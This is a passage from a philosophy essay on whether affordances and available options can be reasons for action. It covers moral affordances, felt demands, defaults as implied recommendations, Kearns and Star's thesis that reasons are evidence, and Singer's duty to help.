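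This account plausibly explains how the footballer can act for a reason without thinking about it, but it doesn't show that his reason is an affordance. He could also have gone right, so "I could go left" doesn't distinguish the two moves. If he went left because the defender was leaning the other way, the defender's stance seems a better candidate for his reason. One could describe the affordance more fully, as a chance to go left without losing the ball, and this would distinguish the moves. But that description helps explain his choice only because it includes the prospect of keeping the ball.

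### From motivating an action to justifying it

Starzak and Schlicht argue that if affordances can be motivating reasons, they should also be potential normative reasons, since we can ask of any reason someone acts on whether it is a good one. The answer depends on whether we judge the action by its moral goodness, by whether it satisfies the agent's desires, or by whether it helps the organism survive and reproduce. Different actions can be best by different standards.

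The fact that we can ask whether a reason is good doesn't show that it ever is. If a gambler bets on seventeen because he dreamt about the number, we can ask whether that was a good reason, but it wasn't. Starzak and Schlicht therefore need cases in which someone who acts on an affordance has a good reason, and in which that reason is the affordance itself.

Suppose a dinner guest notices an open bottle of wine within reach. If we judge by her enjoyment, something counts in favour of pouring a glass, but she is driving home, so something counts against it if we judge by her safety. The bottle affords pouring whichever standard we use, so the affordance can't account for the difference. Now suppose the bottle contains vinegar and we still judge by her enjoyment. The vinegar is as easy to pour as the wine, but she wouldn't enjoy it, so the standard no longer favours pouring. So the standard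 alone didn't justify pouring the wine either. It made the taste of the wine relevant, and the taste counted in favour of pouring.

Starzak and Schlicht could reply that "affords pouring" is too thin a description. In Gibson's broad sense of the word, the bottle also affords the guest a pleasant drink, and that does seem to be a reason for her to pour. If so, affordances can be reasons, as Starzak and Schlicht suggest, but only because the description now includes something good about the action.

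Starzak and Schlicht acknowledge that the biological standard has an odd result. If an organism's normative reasons are whatever promotes its survival and reproduction, simple organisms such as sponges will tend to follow their reasons better than complex ones, because natural selection determines more of what they do. Starzak and Schlicht present their account as an outline for further research, and later work would have to explain how reasons of this kind are related to reasons that a person could consider and act on.

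### Correctness and social practices

Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo (2016), in *Are affordances normative?*, argue that affordances by themselves lack correctness criteria, which are conditions that separate getting something right from getting it wrong. On their view, using an affordance can be correct or incorrect only by the standards of a social practice in a particular situation. For example, the floor of a lift equally affords standing in the far corner and standing right up against the only other passenger. The second is a mistake only because there is a practice of keeping one's distance. Heras-Escribano (2019), in *The normativity of affordances*, uses keeping an appropriate distance in a lift as an example of behaviour that has a normative side even though people do it without deliberating.

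Their opponent, Anthony Chemero, thinks that affordances are normative because people can fail when they try to use them. A path may afford walking to someone who trips on it. Heras Escribano (2015), in *Affordances. Dispositions, normativity and content*, a doctoral thesis that de Pinedo supervised, raises three objections to Chemero. First, tripping is an error in acting, and it doesn't show that the walker perceived the path wrongly. Second, ecological psychology, the tradition that Gibson founded, has no place for perceptual error. Third, the thesis uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody can follow a rule privately. Following a rule requires a difference between being right and merely seeming right to oneself. A person who had never belonged to a community would have nobody to correct her, and could interpret her rule so that anything she did conformed to it.

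Starzak and Schlicht reply that the argument from perceptual error depends on Gibson's claim that perception is direct, which many people dispute. Gibson's example of the adult and the closed glass door does look like a perceptual error. But even if people can misperceive affordances, that only sets a standard for perceiving them correctly. Someone who correctly sees that a door is open still has to find out whether she should go through it.

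Wittgenstein's argument is about rules, and some reasons don't seem to depend on rules. If someone grew up alone on an island where one of the bushes had poisonous berries, the fact that they would kill her would seem to be a reason not to eat them, even though she had no community to correct her. (A follower of Wittgenstein might reply that we are applying our own standard to her from outside.) If she does have that reason, Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo can be right that the possibility of eating a berry contains no norm, but they are wrong if they think that only a social practice can supply one, because the harm the berries would do can also count against eating them.

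### Moral affordances

Peter accepts that most affordances are morally neutral. A hiker can cross a narrow river by jumping or by using the bridge, for example, and usually it makes no moral difference which she does. But some affordances are not neutral, and Peter asks what distinguishes the morally right ones from the rest.

She treats an affordance as a relation between a possible action, an agent and an environment:

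A(x, a, e): environment e affords doing x to agent a.

A wall, for example, affords climbing to an average climber. Someone's open purse gives anyone within reach the affordance of taking the money inside. Taking it would be wrong in most situations, but Peter says it would be right in some, such as those in the Robin Hood stories, where Robin Hood takes money to give to the poor. The affordance is present in either case. So the formula describes what a person can do and leaves open whether she should do it.

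A moral affordance is an opportunity for *fitting* action, meaning action that the circumstances merit. Peter adds fittingness to the formula:

MA(f, a, c): circumstances c give agent a the opportunity to do f, which is the fitting action.

She says "circumstances" instead of "environment" because moral affordances usually come from a whole situation, including other people, rather than a single object. Suppose an old friend sincerely apologises for something she did that was out of character. The person she hurt could forgive her, change the subject or walk out. All three are affordances, but if the apology merits forgiveness, only forgiving is a moral affordance. The injured person may feel that the apology calls for forgiveness even while she is still resentful.

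Eranda Jayawickreme and Chemero had earlier suggested that ethics needs a moral *analogue* of affordances, because climbing a wall can go well or badly, but not in a moral sense. Peter agrees that the two senses differ but sees no need for an analogue, because forgiving someone and taking her money are possibilities for action like any others. Ethics can therefore use ordinary affordances and select the fitting ones. This is compatible with saying that affordances by themselves lack correctness criteria, since fittingness supplies the criterion.

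The account is true only if actions can be fitting, which many philosophers deny. They apply fittingness only to attitudes, because they think each kind of attitude has an internal standard. Admiration, for example, is for what is admirable, so it isn't fitting to admire a saucer of mud. Taking money out of a purse has no comparable internal standard.

Peter answers that internal standards don't settle what is fitting even for attitudes. When someone close to us dies, sadness meets its internal standard. But if a bereaved woman is looking after small children who don't understand what has happened and would feel abandoned, Peter thinks it might be fitting for her to set her sadness aside. A friend's success at something you have failed to achieve may be enviable, yet her efforts may merit your wholehearted happiness. Peter concludes that a response is fitting because of its relation to the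 whole situation, and that an action can have that relation as easily as an attitude can.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson would say that this confuses whether an emotion is accurate with whether there is reason to hide or postpone it. The bereaved person's sadness is accurate, since she has lost someone, and the children's needs are a reason to hide or postpone it. That seems the more natural description. Peter grants the distinction and says she is asking whether a response is morally appropriate, not whether it suits its object as a response of that type. But "fitting" then means something close to "morally appropriate in the circumstances", and calling a moral affordance an opportunity for fitting action doesn't yet settle which opportunities are moral affordances.

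Peter deliberately leaves open what makes an action fitting. In the Robin Hood case, the obvious candidate is poor people's need for the money. The open purse makes it possible to help them, but on this reading it favours taking the money no more than when the thief wants to keep it.

### Fittingness instead of reasons or obligations

Peter rejects the simpler view that people perceive reasons or obligations, because she thinks neither matches the experience she wants to explain. A reason may lose to other reasons, but someone who sees a child fall into a pond experiences rescuing the child as what she should do, rather than experiencing the child's danger as one consideration among several. What there is *most* reason to do would settle what she should do, but Peter says that discovering this requires weighing reasons, whereas the experience comes without deliberation.

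That argument seems too quick. What someone has most reason to do depends on how strong her reasons are, but she may be able to recognise it without consciously weighing them. Mitchell describes an expert chess player who sees a position as immediately calling for a certain response. Fittingness also raises the same difficulty. On Peter's account, whether it is fitting to be sad depends on the children as well as on the death. If someone can perceive at once which response fits a whole situation, it is unclear why she couldn't perceive at once which response she has most reason to give.

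Obligations match the experience better, because they settle what to do and have authority whatever the agent wants. But Peter thinks they are too strong for some cases. People can feel called upon to do more than their duty. A walker might feel that she should give her coat to a shivering stranger, even if keeping it would not be wrong.

Another problem is what kind of thing obligations are. They could be basic features of reality that nothing in the natural world explains. Peter finds this too much to accept, partly because of J. L. Mackie's criticism of objective values. Obligations could instead arise from human psychology or from the cultural evolution of moral codes. Peter objects that they would then depend on us, while the demands people experience seem to have authority independently of us.

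Fittingness is supposed to avoid these problems. Like an obligation, it concerns how to respond overall, but it isn't binding, so a person who fails to respond fittingly need not deserve any sanction. Peter compares it to truth as the aim of belief. The same action is often both fitting and obligatory, but grieving for someone you loved is fitting and normally not obligatory. If keeping a promise prevents someone from responding fittingly, Peter holds that the obligation to keep the promise takes priority. She finds a similar distinction in A. C. Ewing, who in 1939 distinguished the act that best fits a situation from one that it would be morally bad to omit.

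Fittingness therefore describes the cases of the walker with the coat and the injured friend well. It is less convincing for the pond, where the onlooker seems to experience rescuing the child as something she has to do. Peter agrees that the onlooker has an obligation, but explains it by the balance of reasons and doesn't think the onlooker experiences it. So on Peter's account, the onlooker experiences the most binding demand in these examples only in a weaker form.

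The advantage over theories of obligation also depends on where fittingness comes from. Peter points out that nothing in her account requires facts outside the natural world, but she doesn't say which natural facts make a response fitting. A later account that based fittingness on human psychology or custom would be open to the objection she raises against obligations with that origin.

### Demands from the moral community

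Another possibility is that the authority comes from other people. Schaab's *Relations All the Way Down*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, starts from theories that obligations arise from the legitimate demands people can make on one another. If your cousin demands that you repay a loan, the demand gives you a reason to repay it. These theories have trouble with a stranger in pain who hasn't demanded anything. Schaab suggests that the stranger's pain affords helping, and that we perceive the situation as *addressing* us, so that it carries a demand even if the stranger is silent.

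Schaab appeals to how people learn to perceive such situations. A parent's concern or disapproval affects what a child sees as calling for a response before the child can reason about what is appropriate. Shared practices then sustain this way of seeing. Schaab concludes that situations "speak to us, with the voice of the moral community", and describes the project as "exploratory and somewhat adventurous". The account is best read as a hypothesis about where felt demands come from, and the argument for it still has to be worked out.

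The hypothesis would explain why a demand can seem to come from outside when nobody present is making one. But upbringing can also teach people to feel demands that nobody is entitled to make. Where gentlemen fought duels, a man's family and friends might all have taught him to see an insult as requiring a challenge. If his community's backing is enough to turn a felt demand into a reason, he had a reason to risk killing someone over an insult. If only legitimate demands give reasons, something other than his upbringing has to make them legitimate.

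Schaab might answer by appealing to Stephen Darwall, who holds that we must presuppose the moral community's demand whenever we hold someone to an obligation. That community need not agree with the duellist's friends. But the developmental evidence concerns actual parents and customs, so it can't show that the demands a child learns to perceive come from the community Darwall has in mind.

### Whether a felt demand is evidence of a real one

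In *The Phenomenology of Moral Experience* (1955), Maurice Mandelbaum wrote that some situations appear to make direct demands on us, and that these demands appear to come from outside us. Peter and Schaab want to explain these experiences, and Peter assumes that at least some of them are accurate.

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons take the experience seriously but deny that it entails any moral facts beyond the natural world. Someone can tell by introspection that a demand seems to have independent authority, but not that it does. On their theory, a moral judgement is a psychological commitment to how things ought to be, and a person can have that commitment and the feeling of authority whether or not there is an objective moral reality. William FitzPatrick objects that this makes the experience misleading, because the demand seems not to depend on our psychology. His objection counts against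 the theory, but refutes it only if we already know that the demand is independent of our psychology.

An experience can be evidence of something without entailing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, but lines that look unequal usually are unequal. Felt demands could likewise be evidence of real demands if they tended to occur when there was one, so it matters what produces them.

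Susanna Siegel and Mitchell disagree about how to explain a case in which two people hear the same music as inviting them to dance, but only one feels moved to do it. According to Mitchell, Siegel thinks the music sounds different to the listener who feels moved. That listener hears it as something to dance to, and also hears the invitation as already being answered. Siegel calls this an "answerability" content, and Mitchell writes it as "it is answered that: music is to-be-danced-to".

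Mitchell objects that two people could have experiences with the same answerability content and still feel differently. A spectator watching a footballer approach the ball in front of an open goal may see the ball as something to be kicked, and see that call as answered, without feeling, as the footballer does, that *she* has to kick it. Siegel could add that the footballer perceives the call as answered "by me", but Mitchell doubts that it makes sense to say that a ball or an eclair *looks* answered by me. Putting "by me" elsewhere in the content, so that the ball looks like something for me to kick, would require a capacity for self-representation that infants and animals probably lack.

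His own explanation is that the body gets ready to act. The diner in front of the dessert trolley sees the eclairs as to-be-eaten and feels the muscles of his hand and forearm preparing to take one. Because this preparation is automatic, he feels as if the eclairs were commanding him.

On either account, the feeling doesn't show that the diner is obliged to eat an eclair. If Mitchell is right, the sense of authority comes from the diner's own body, which would have prepared itself in the same way if the eclairs had belonged to the next table. If Siegel is right, the diner's experience may be accurate, but if so, it is accurate because he is responding to the eclairs, not because he is obliged to respond to them.

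Mitchell's explanation works less well for moral demands. Forgiving someone doesn't involve any particular movement, so it is hard to say what an injured friend's muscles are preparing for when she feels she must forgive. An oncoming sneeze is involuntary, but nobody experiences it as an order, though Mitchell could reply that the person about to sneeze doesn't perceive anything as to be sneezed at. Even if bodily readiness explains why a ringing telephone seems to demand an answer, it would be premature to dismiss every felt moral demand as bodily readiness.

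*Perceptualism and the epistemology of normative reasons* gives felt demands more credit. It treats them as appearances of reasons, much as a visual experience is an appearance of shapes and colours, but only for reasons that depend on the agent's own concerns. In one example, a colleague stands too close while talking to you, and you feel that you have to step back. The demand gets its authority from your own wish to keep a comfortable distance, and it doesn't feel like someone else's order. The feeling is therefore fairly good evidence that stepping back would give you something you want, but no evidence of the demands Mandelbaum described, which seem to apply to people whatever they want.

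A felt pull can also continue after someone has decided against the action. Watzl (2014), in *Perceptual Guidance*, imagines a piece of chocolate cake on the kitchen counter. You aren't hungry, and you ate too much cake last night, but whenever you see it, it looks as if it wants you to eat it. If you give in, the pull makes your action intelligible to you in a way a reflex wouldn't be, though you may not approve of it. Someone who thinks felt demands are appearances of reasons could say that your taste for cake still gives you a weak reason to eat it. But you can't tell from the cake's appeal that this reason is weak, or that last night's cake counts against eating more.

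Someone who doubts her eyes in the Müller-Lyer illusion can measure the lines. To check a felt demand, she has to look for something that would make it a real one, such as a promise, another person's need or an order from someone entitled to give it. A lifeguard has often been able to check. She has swum out to people who turned out to be waving to their friends, and her sense that a swimmer needs her has probably become more reliable over the years. The diner's feeling that he must have the eclairs has had no such correction and may have more to do with his appetite and the pastry chef's skill. Even the lifeguard's feeling is only a sign that someone needs help. If she swims out and finds that the swimmer is all right, she has no reason to bring him in, however strongly she felt that she had to.

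## The view that an option's presence is evidence about what to do

The lifeguard's sense that a swimmer needs her is evidence because it has usually been right. An option's presence can also be evidence if somebody chose to offer it. People tend to offer options for a purpose, so someone who sees what is on offer can learn about the person offering it, and sometimes about what to choose. Depending on how an option came to be there, its presence can therefore be more than an enabler, which only lets other facts count as reasons.

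### What a menu can reveal

The economist Amartya Sen imagines someone whom a distant acquaintance invites in for tea. If the choice is between having tea and going home, he has tea. But if the acquaintance also offers him cocaine, he goes home. He leaves because of what he learns about his host from the offer, even though the tea is the same and he would never have taken the cocaine. Sen calls this the "epistemic value" of a menu, meaning what a person can learn from the set of options in front of him.

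Many economists would have called the guest inconsistent. Write C(S) for what he chooses from a set of options S:

- C({tea, home}) = tea
- C({tea, home, cocaine}) = home

A standard condition on rational choice requires that someone who chooses an option from a set also choose it from any subset that includes it. The guest violates this condition by going home when he has three options but staying when he has only two of them. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that the idea behind such conditions is "essentially confused" because nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims.

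A defender of the condition could say that tea with a man who keeps cocaine is a different option from tea with an ordinary host, so the guest never faced the same option twice. That is a fair description of the case, but if an option can become a different option whenever the menu changes, nearly any pattern of choices will satisfy the condition.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a happier case in *Games and Decisions* (1957). A man in a strange city walks into a modest restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon or steak. He would order steak in a good restaurant, but he doesn't trust this one, so he orders the salmon. The waiter returns and apologises for not mentioning that the chef also has snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak.

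The diner has concluded that a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, a bad one is worth nothing, and the salmon is worth 6 at any restaurant. At first he thinks there is an even chance that the restaurant is good, so the steak is worth 5 on average and he orders the salmon. Then the waiter tells him that the restaurant also serves frog's legs. If good restaurants serve them three times as often as bad ones, the chance that this one is good rises to 0.75, and the steak is now worth 7.5 on average. The news gives him a reason to order the steak, but not the frog's legs.

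A person's choice can change with the menu even when he learns nothing from the change. A guest who thinks it rude to take the largest slice of cake will take the smaller of two slices. If his host adds an even larger slice, he will take the one he would otherwise have left. He has learned nothing about the cake or the host, but the slice he wanted is no longer the largest.

### The inference in numbers

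Suppose a new employee opens her firm's expenses program, which has 100 functions. The designer wants people in her job to use ten of them, and he puts nine of those ten on the opening screen. He also puts 27 of the other 90 there, mostly because other departments need them. The employee knows these proportions but not which ten functions are meant for her job.

Before she looks at the screen, the probability that the designer wants her to use a given function is 0.1. A function appears on the screen with probability 0.9 if he wants her to use it and 0.3 if he doesn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

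P(wanted | listed) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25

The screen shows 36 functions, and the designer wants her to use nine of them. Seeing a function there raises the probability that he wants her to use it from 10% to 25%, so he probably still doesn't. She learns more when a function is missing, because he wants her to use only one of the 64 functions that are not on the screen.

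Seeing a function listed is evidence because 0.9 and 0.3 differ. If the designer listed the functions he didn't want her to use with probability 0.05 instead, seeing one listed would raise the probability that he wants her to use it to two in three. If the program listed every function automatically, as software often does with the tools it offers an AI agent, both figures would be 1 and the probability would stay at 0.1. She could still use the functions, but she would learn nothing about what the designer wants from seeing them listed.

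The designer's wanting her to use a function also doesn't guarantee that she ought to use it. Suppose the probability that she ought to is 0.8 if he wants her to and 0.2 if he doesn't. Seeing the function listed then raises the overall probability that she ought to use it from 0.26 to 0.35.

Now suppose a fraudster has copied the program to steal her bank details. He lists functions in the same proportions, so a listed function is still more likely to be one he wants her to use, but his wanting her to use it is now evidence that she shouldn't. If we swap the last two figures, so that there is a 0.2 chance that she ought to use a function he wants her to use and a 0.8 chance for any other, seeing a function listed lowers the probability that she ought to use it from 0.74 to 0.65. If she thinks the screen is equally likely to be the designer's or the fraudster's, the two effects cancel out.

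Even if she knew that the designer wanted her to use a function, that wouldn't by itself oblige her to use it. Her manager may be entitled to tell her how to claim expenses, but a designer usually isn't.

### Defaults as implied recommendations

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference mostly with defaults, which are what people get if they do nothing, such as a pension plan that enrols new employees unless they opt out. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. In one, participants acted as policymakers and chose the default. Those who were willing to be organ donors, and who thought that others ought to be, were more likely to make donation the default. In others, participants learned which default some policymakers had chosen, and inferred that those who made donation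 the default were more likely to be donors themselves and to think that people ought to donate.

These results match the two parts of the calculation. A default is evidence of its setter's opinion only if people with different opinions tend to set different defaults, and that evidence influences others only if they draw the inference. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports that the first three experiments all replicated in a preregistered study of 602 participants in the United States. In an added condition with no default, participants still drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes. Having no default seemed to them more like a default of not enrolling than a default of enrolling, so people may read less into a policy that leaves them alone.

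The replication left out the fourth experiment, so it is stronger evidence that people draw these inferences than that the inferences make them keep the default. A field study cited in *Choice architecture 2.0* (Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox, 2017) offers some evidence for the second claim. About a third of the employees who had stayed with their default retirement plan said they did so because they believed it was the recommended one. People also keep defaults for other reasons, and *Default pull* mentions inattention, the burden of switching and loss aversion, meaning that giving up the default feels worse than gaining an alternative feels good.

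Krijnen and colleagues argue that people who face a set of options often ask why someone arranged it that way. One of their examples resembles Sen's. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi let employees commit to saving more after a future pay rise, and saving went up. They made the offer only to employees who had already declined to start saving immediately. John Beshears and his colleagues offered a similar commitment but let employees choose directly between starting now and starting later, and saving went down. By offering "later" as an option, the employer may have suggested that saving wasn't urgent, and a follow-up laboratory experiment supported that explanation.

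If a suggestion works partly as advice, it should have less influence when people know that nobody chose it. Krijnen and colleagues describe online experiments on charitable giving that tested this. A low reference amount pulled donations down more when the experimenters presented it as a suggestion than when they said they had picked it at random. The random amount is like a function in the program that lists them all automatically.

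The hostile case also has real counterparts. Defaults set by people the chooser distrusts have failed or backfired in laboratory and field studies. In a 2011 comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, McKenzie said his own findings show that people are sensitive to how trustworthy the source of a default is. In 2016 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a bill to make everyone an organ donor unless they opted out. The next month, before the bill had become law, about 40 times as many people as usual registered as non-donors.

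Krijnen and colleagues think that many of the Dutch saw the bill as an attempt at coercion. There is a simpler explanation for some of them. The new law would have counted silence as consent, so people who had never wanted to donate now had to say so. But this doesn't explain why people who had already consented withdrew their consent.

Other research casts doubt on how much defaults reveal. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes experiments by Margaret Neale and three colleagues in which people trying to influence others didn't consistently use defaults to do it. In the published results, only about half of the participants asked to steer someone towards an option made it the default. If people who *don't* want an option chosen also make it the default half the time, a default is no evidence of what the person who set it wants. McKenzie's participants were choosing a policy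 they approved of, which may be why their defaults reflected their preferences. Inferring a preference from a default could therefore be sound for a public policy but unsound when a colleague set the default without much thought.

The order and grouping of options may also convey information. In one study that Krijnen and colleagues discuss, medical providers read descriptions of patients' symptoms and chose a medication from a list. They prescribed the milder drugs more often when the list named each one separately than when it grouped them under one heading. They may have taken a separate listing as a sign that a drug was widely used. However, earlier experiments on grouping were designed to exclude such inferences and still found an effect, so attention or a tendency to spread choices across groups must explain part of the effect.

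### How large the effect of a default is

In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When they had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed, compared with 82 per cent when they had to opt out. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and estimated a smaller average effect, of 0.68 standard deviations. By a common conversion, that would raise the number of people choosing an option from 50 in a hundred to about 77. The effect varied a lot between studies, and tended to be larger where people could take the default as an endorsement.

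These figures may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. The dispute has mostly been about nudges in general, which are changes to how options are presented that leave people free to choose any of them. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges and estimated an average effect of 0.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied that year that correcting for publication bias reduces this to 0.04, which would raise the number of people choosing an option from 50 in a hundred to only 52.

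The 0.04 figure doesn't apply directly to defaults, because it also covers interventions such as reminders and labels. The corrected results were inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults. The average effect of a default is probably smaller than 0.68, but this dispute doesn't provide a good estimate of how much smaller. The averages also don't show how much of the effect comes from people reading the default as advice.

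### Reasons as evidence

Suppose the employee's screen really is evidence that she ought to use a function. It may seem that the reason to use it must still be something else, such as the time it would save her, just as a berry's colour seemed to be only a sign of its food value. Kearns and Star, in *Reasons as Evidence*, reject this division. They defend the following thesis, where φ can stand for an action or a belief:

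A fact F is a reason for an agent to φ if and only if F is evidence that the agent ought to φ.

On this thesis, the berry's colour is itself a reason to eat it. The function's place on the screen is also a reason to use it, because it raises the probability that the employee ought to do so from 0.26 to 0.35. If the program lists everything automatically, the function's place on the screen is no longer a reason. The thesis therefore allows an option's presence to be a reason in some cases but not in all.

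One of Kearns and Star's six arguments starts from how people use the word "reason". The wet ground can be a reason both to believe that it is raining and to take an umbrella, and a single use of the word covers both the belief and the action. This would be surprising if the two kinds of reason had nothing in common. Reasons for belief are evidence, so the simplest view is that reasons for action are evidence too.

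They also argue that people often work out correctly what they ought to do by considering their reasons, which would be a miracle if reasons weren't evidence of what they ought to do. Conversely, if such evidence didn't count as a reason, someone could find out what she ought to do without considering any of her reasons. An opponent can accept that this is possible, because someone who follows a trustworthy doctor's advice to stop taking a drug may know that she ought to stop and have no idea why.

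The thesis also explains what makes a reason strong or weak, which other theories often leave obscure. Kearns and Star hold that a reason is stronger the more it raises the probability that one ought to act. Suppose John's foot is trapped under his car. His agony makes it very probable that a passer-by ought to help him. His offer of five pounds for help raises the probability less, so it is a weaker reason.

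Misleading evidence makes the thesis harder to accept. A thirsty man is about to drink a liquid that looks like water but contains a deadly poison. The liquid's appearance is evidence that he ought to drink it, so the thesis implies that he has a reason to. Niko Kolodny denies that the man has any real reason to drink, although it may be rational for him to intend to. Kearns and Star reply only that philosophers' intuitions about such cases differ.

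### Objections from Broome and Brunero

John Broome objects that reasons help to explain what someone ought to do, whereas evidence may only indicate it. If a reliable book says that you ought to eat cabbage, that is evidence that you ought to, but it doesn't seem to be part of why you ought to. Kearns and Star (2013), in *Weighing Reasons*, answer that either the book's advice does help to explain why you ought to eat cabbage, by being evidence for it, or it is a reason without explaining anything. They add that even the healthiness of cabbage may not be the ultimate explanation, which might lie in facts about welfare. But healthiness at least describes something that eating cabbage would do for you, whereas cabbage would be just as good to eat if the book didn't recommend it.

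Broome also points out that evidence and reasons seem to be weighed against different things. In his example, Professor Brassica writes a book telling everyone to eat cabbage, and Professor Arnica writes one saying that Brassica's experiments were flawed. Arnica has given evidence that it is not the case that you ought to eat cabbage. She hasn't given evidence that you ought not to eat it, so on Kearns and Star's own thesis she hasn't given you a reason against eating it. Broome concludes that weighing reasons can't be the same as weighing evidence, because reasons to do something are weighed against reasons not to do it.

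Kearns and Star deny that reasons compete only with opposing reasons. In one of their examples, someone offers Stephen a tasty, healthy meal, which is a reason for him to eat it. Someone else offers him an identical meal, and he can't eat both. The second offer weighs against the conclusion that he ought to eat the first meal, but it isn't a reason not to eat the first meal. This seems right, and it meets Broome's objection. The example also shows that adding an option can change what a person ought to do even when it gives her no new information about the existing options.

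John Brunero's first counterexample is meant to show that a reason need not be evidence. As Kearns and Star report it, someone is choosing a Mother's Day present, and his father would be happy if he bought a certain gift. That seems to be a reason to buy it. But the father's taste is so bad that whenever he would be happy with a gift, there are stronger reasons not to buy it. The father's approval is therefore evidence that the son ought *not* to buy the gift, much as the fraudster's listing was evidence against using a function.

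One reply is that the father's happiness may be no reason in this case, for example because he is insensitive to what his wife wants. Another is that his happiness is evidence relative to part of what the son knows, if we set aside the father's record. Kearns and Star admit that they would like to say more about which facts to set aside. Without a rule for this, it is hard to know what the thesis implies about any particular list or default, since the record of whoever set it determines whether it is evidence.

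Kearns and Star prefer to reply that the father's happiness could raise both the probability that one ought to buy the gift and the probability that one ought not to, while lowering the probability that buying it is merely permissible. That could happen if the father were usually wrong. But if the reasons against a gift he likes always outweigh the reasons for it, his happiness reduces the probability that one ought to buy it to zero rather than raising it. Kearns and Star therefore need one of their other replies for the case as Brunero describes it.

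Brunero's second counterexample is meant to show that evidence need not be a reason. In it, you have promised to do something and have no reason not to do it. The absence of opposing reasons makes it more probable that you ought to keep the promise, but it doesn't seem to be a further reason to keep it. When you have no reason to do something, such as scratching lightly at a table, the absence of reasons against it doesn't count in favour of it.

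Kearns and Star agree about the table, but say that the promise makes a difference. They imagine Bob, who gets depressed whenever he has no reason *not* to take antidepressants, so having no reason not to take them is a reason for him to take them. They argue that a promise might likewise turn the absence of opposing reasons into a reason. Bob's case shows that this absence can be a reason, but not that it is one when someone has made a promise, because it makes Bob depressed and doesn't affect the promiser in that way.

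The same problem arises for ability. Learning that Sue is fit enough to rake the leaves made her neighbour more confident that she ought to, so by Kearns and Star's definition her fitness looks like a reason for her to rake. They could accept that, or say that we should leave her promise out of the background evidence when we judge whether her fitness is a reason. If they accept it, their thesis removes much of the difference between favourers and enablers, which is a serious drawback for anyone who found Dancy's distinction convincing.

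Evidence that nobody has raises a further difficulty. Kearns and Star think that Bob's fingerprints on a murder weapon are a reason to believe he is the murderer even if no one has found them. In *Do Reasons and Evidence Share the Same Residence* (2016), Clayton Littlejohn argues that this makes it hard to see how practical reasoning could be non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. He argues that because Kearns and Star treat reasons for action as evidence, they can't avoid the difficulty by saying that people must possess their evidence but not their reasons.

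Evidence that someone ought to take a means can also be evidence that they ought to pursue the end it serves. Suppose a man finds "buy stamps" on a list he wrote and has forgotten what the stamps were for. The note is evidence that he ought to buy stamps, and so that he ought to post something. It may well be sensible for him to search his desk for a letter. But when he finds it, his reason to post it is that his sister is waiting for a reply, and nobody would say that the note also counts in favour of posting it.

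Once he has read his sister's letter, the note gives him no further evidence about whether to answer her. Similarly, while the employee knows nothing else about a function, its place on the opening screen may be a good enough reason to try it, if evidence can be a reason at all. Once she has tried it and knows that it would save her an hour a month, she should not count the designer's decision to put it there as an extra reason to use it.

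## The view that being able to help creates a duty

An employee who ignores a function that would save her an hour a month loses only her own time, but someone who could save another person's life seems to have much less choice about whether to act. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) gives the best-known argument for a duty to help in such cases. Singer wrote it in November 1971, after poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had driven at least nine million people from their homes in East Bengal. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million. The world had given about £65 million, including £14.75 million from Britain, which had already spent more than £275 million on developing the supersonic airliner Concorde.

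### Singer's argument, premise by premise

Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though he will get his clothes muddy. Peter thinks an onlooker perceives the rescue as the fitting response, but Singer's argument doesn't depend on how the scene looks to anyone. He explains the duty by a general principle, which he then applies to the refugees. The *Study Guide Peter Singer's Famine, Affluence, and Morality* sets out four premises, which come to this:

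1. It is very bad for people to suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. We can prevent some of this by giving money to effective charities instead of buying things for ourselves.
3. Many of the things we buy don't matter morally, so we could go without them and lose nothing significant.
4. If we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to prevent it.
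5. So we ought to give the money to effective charities instead of buying those things.

Hardly anyone denies that starvation is bad, and the claims about charities and shopping are mostly matters of fact. The argument's moral force comes from the principle in step 4. Singer also defends a stronger version, on which we must give until giving more would sacrifice something *comparable* to the harm we prevent. That could mean giving until another pound would cause us as much suffering as it relieved. Even the weaker version condemns buying new clothes just to look well dressed, which most people see nothing wrong with.

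The agent's power appears in step 2 and again as a condition in the principle. Write B for "something very bad will happen unless the agent acts", P for "the agent has the power to prevent it" and N for "preventing it would cost nothing morally significant". The principle is then:

(B and P and N) → the agent ought to prevent it

All three conditions are needed. There is no duty to pull a child out of the pond if she is only splashing about, if the passer-by is paralysed, or if he would have to let go of another child who can't swim. The formula treats the conditions alike, so it doesn't show which of them counts in favour of acting. But if the child is only splashing about, the passer-by's power to lift her out gives him no reason to do it. The danger to the child favours the rescue, and his power is only an enabler, like Sue's ability to rake the leaves.

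An enabler can still make a great difference to what people owe. Singer says that fast transport and instant communication have changed our moral situation, because relief workers can now direct a donor's money to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as to someone in the donor's own street. A clerk who read about a distant famine in 1770 could do almost nothing about it. If Singer is right, a clerk in 1971 had a duty to help that the earlier clerk lacked, although hunger was no worse.

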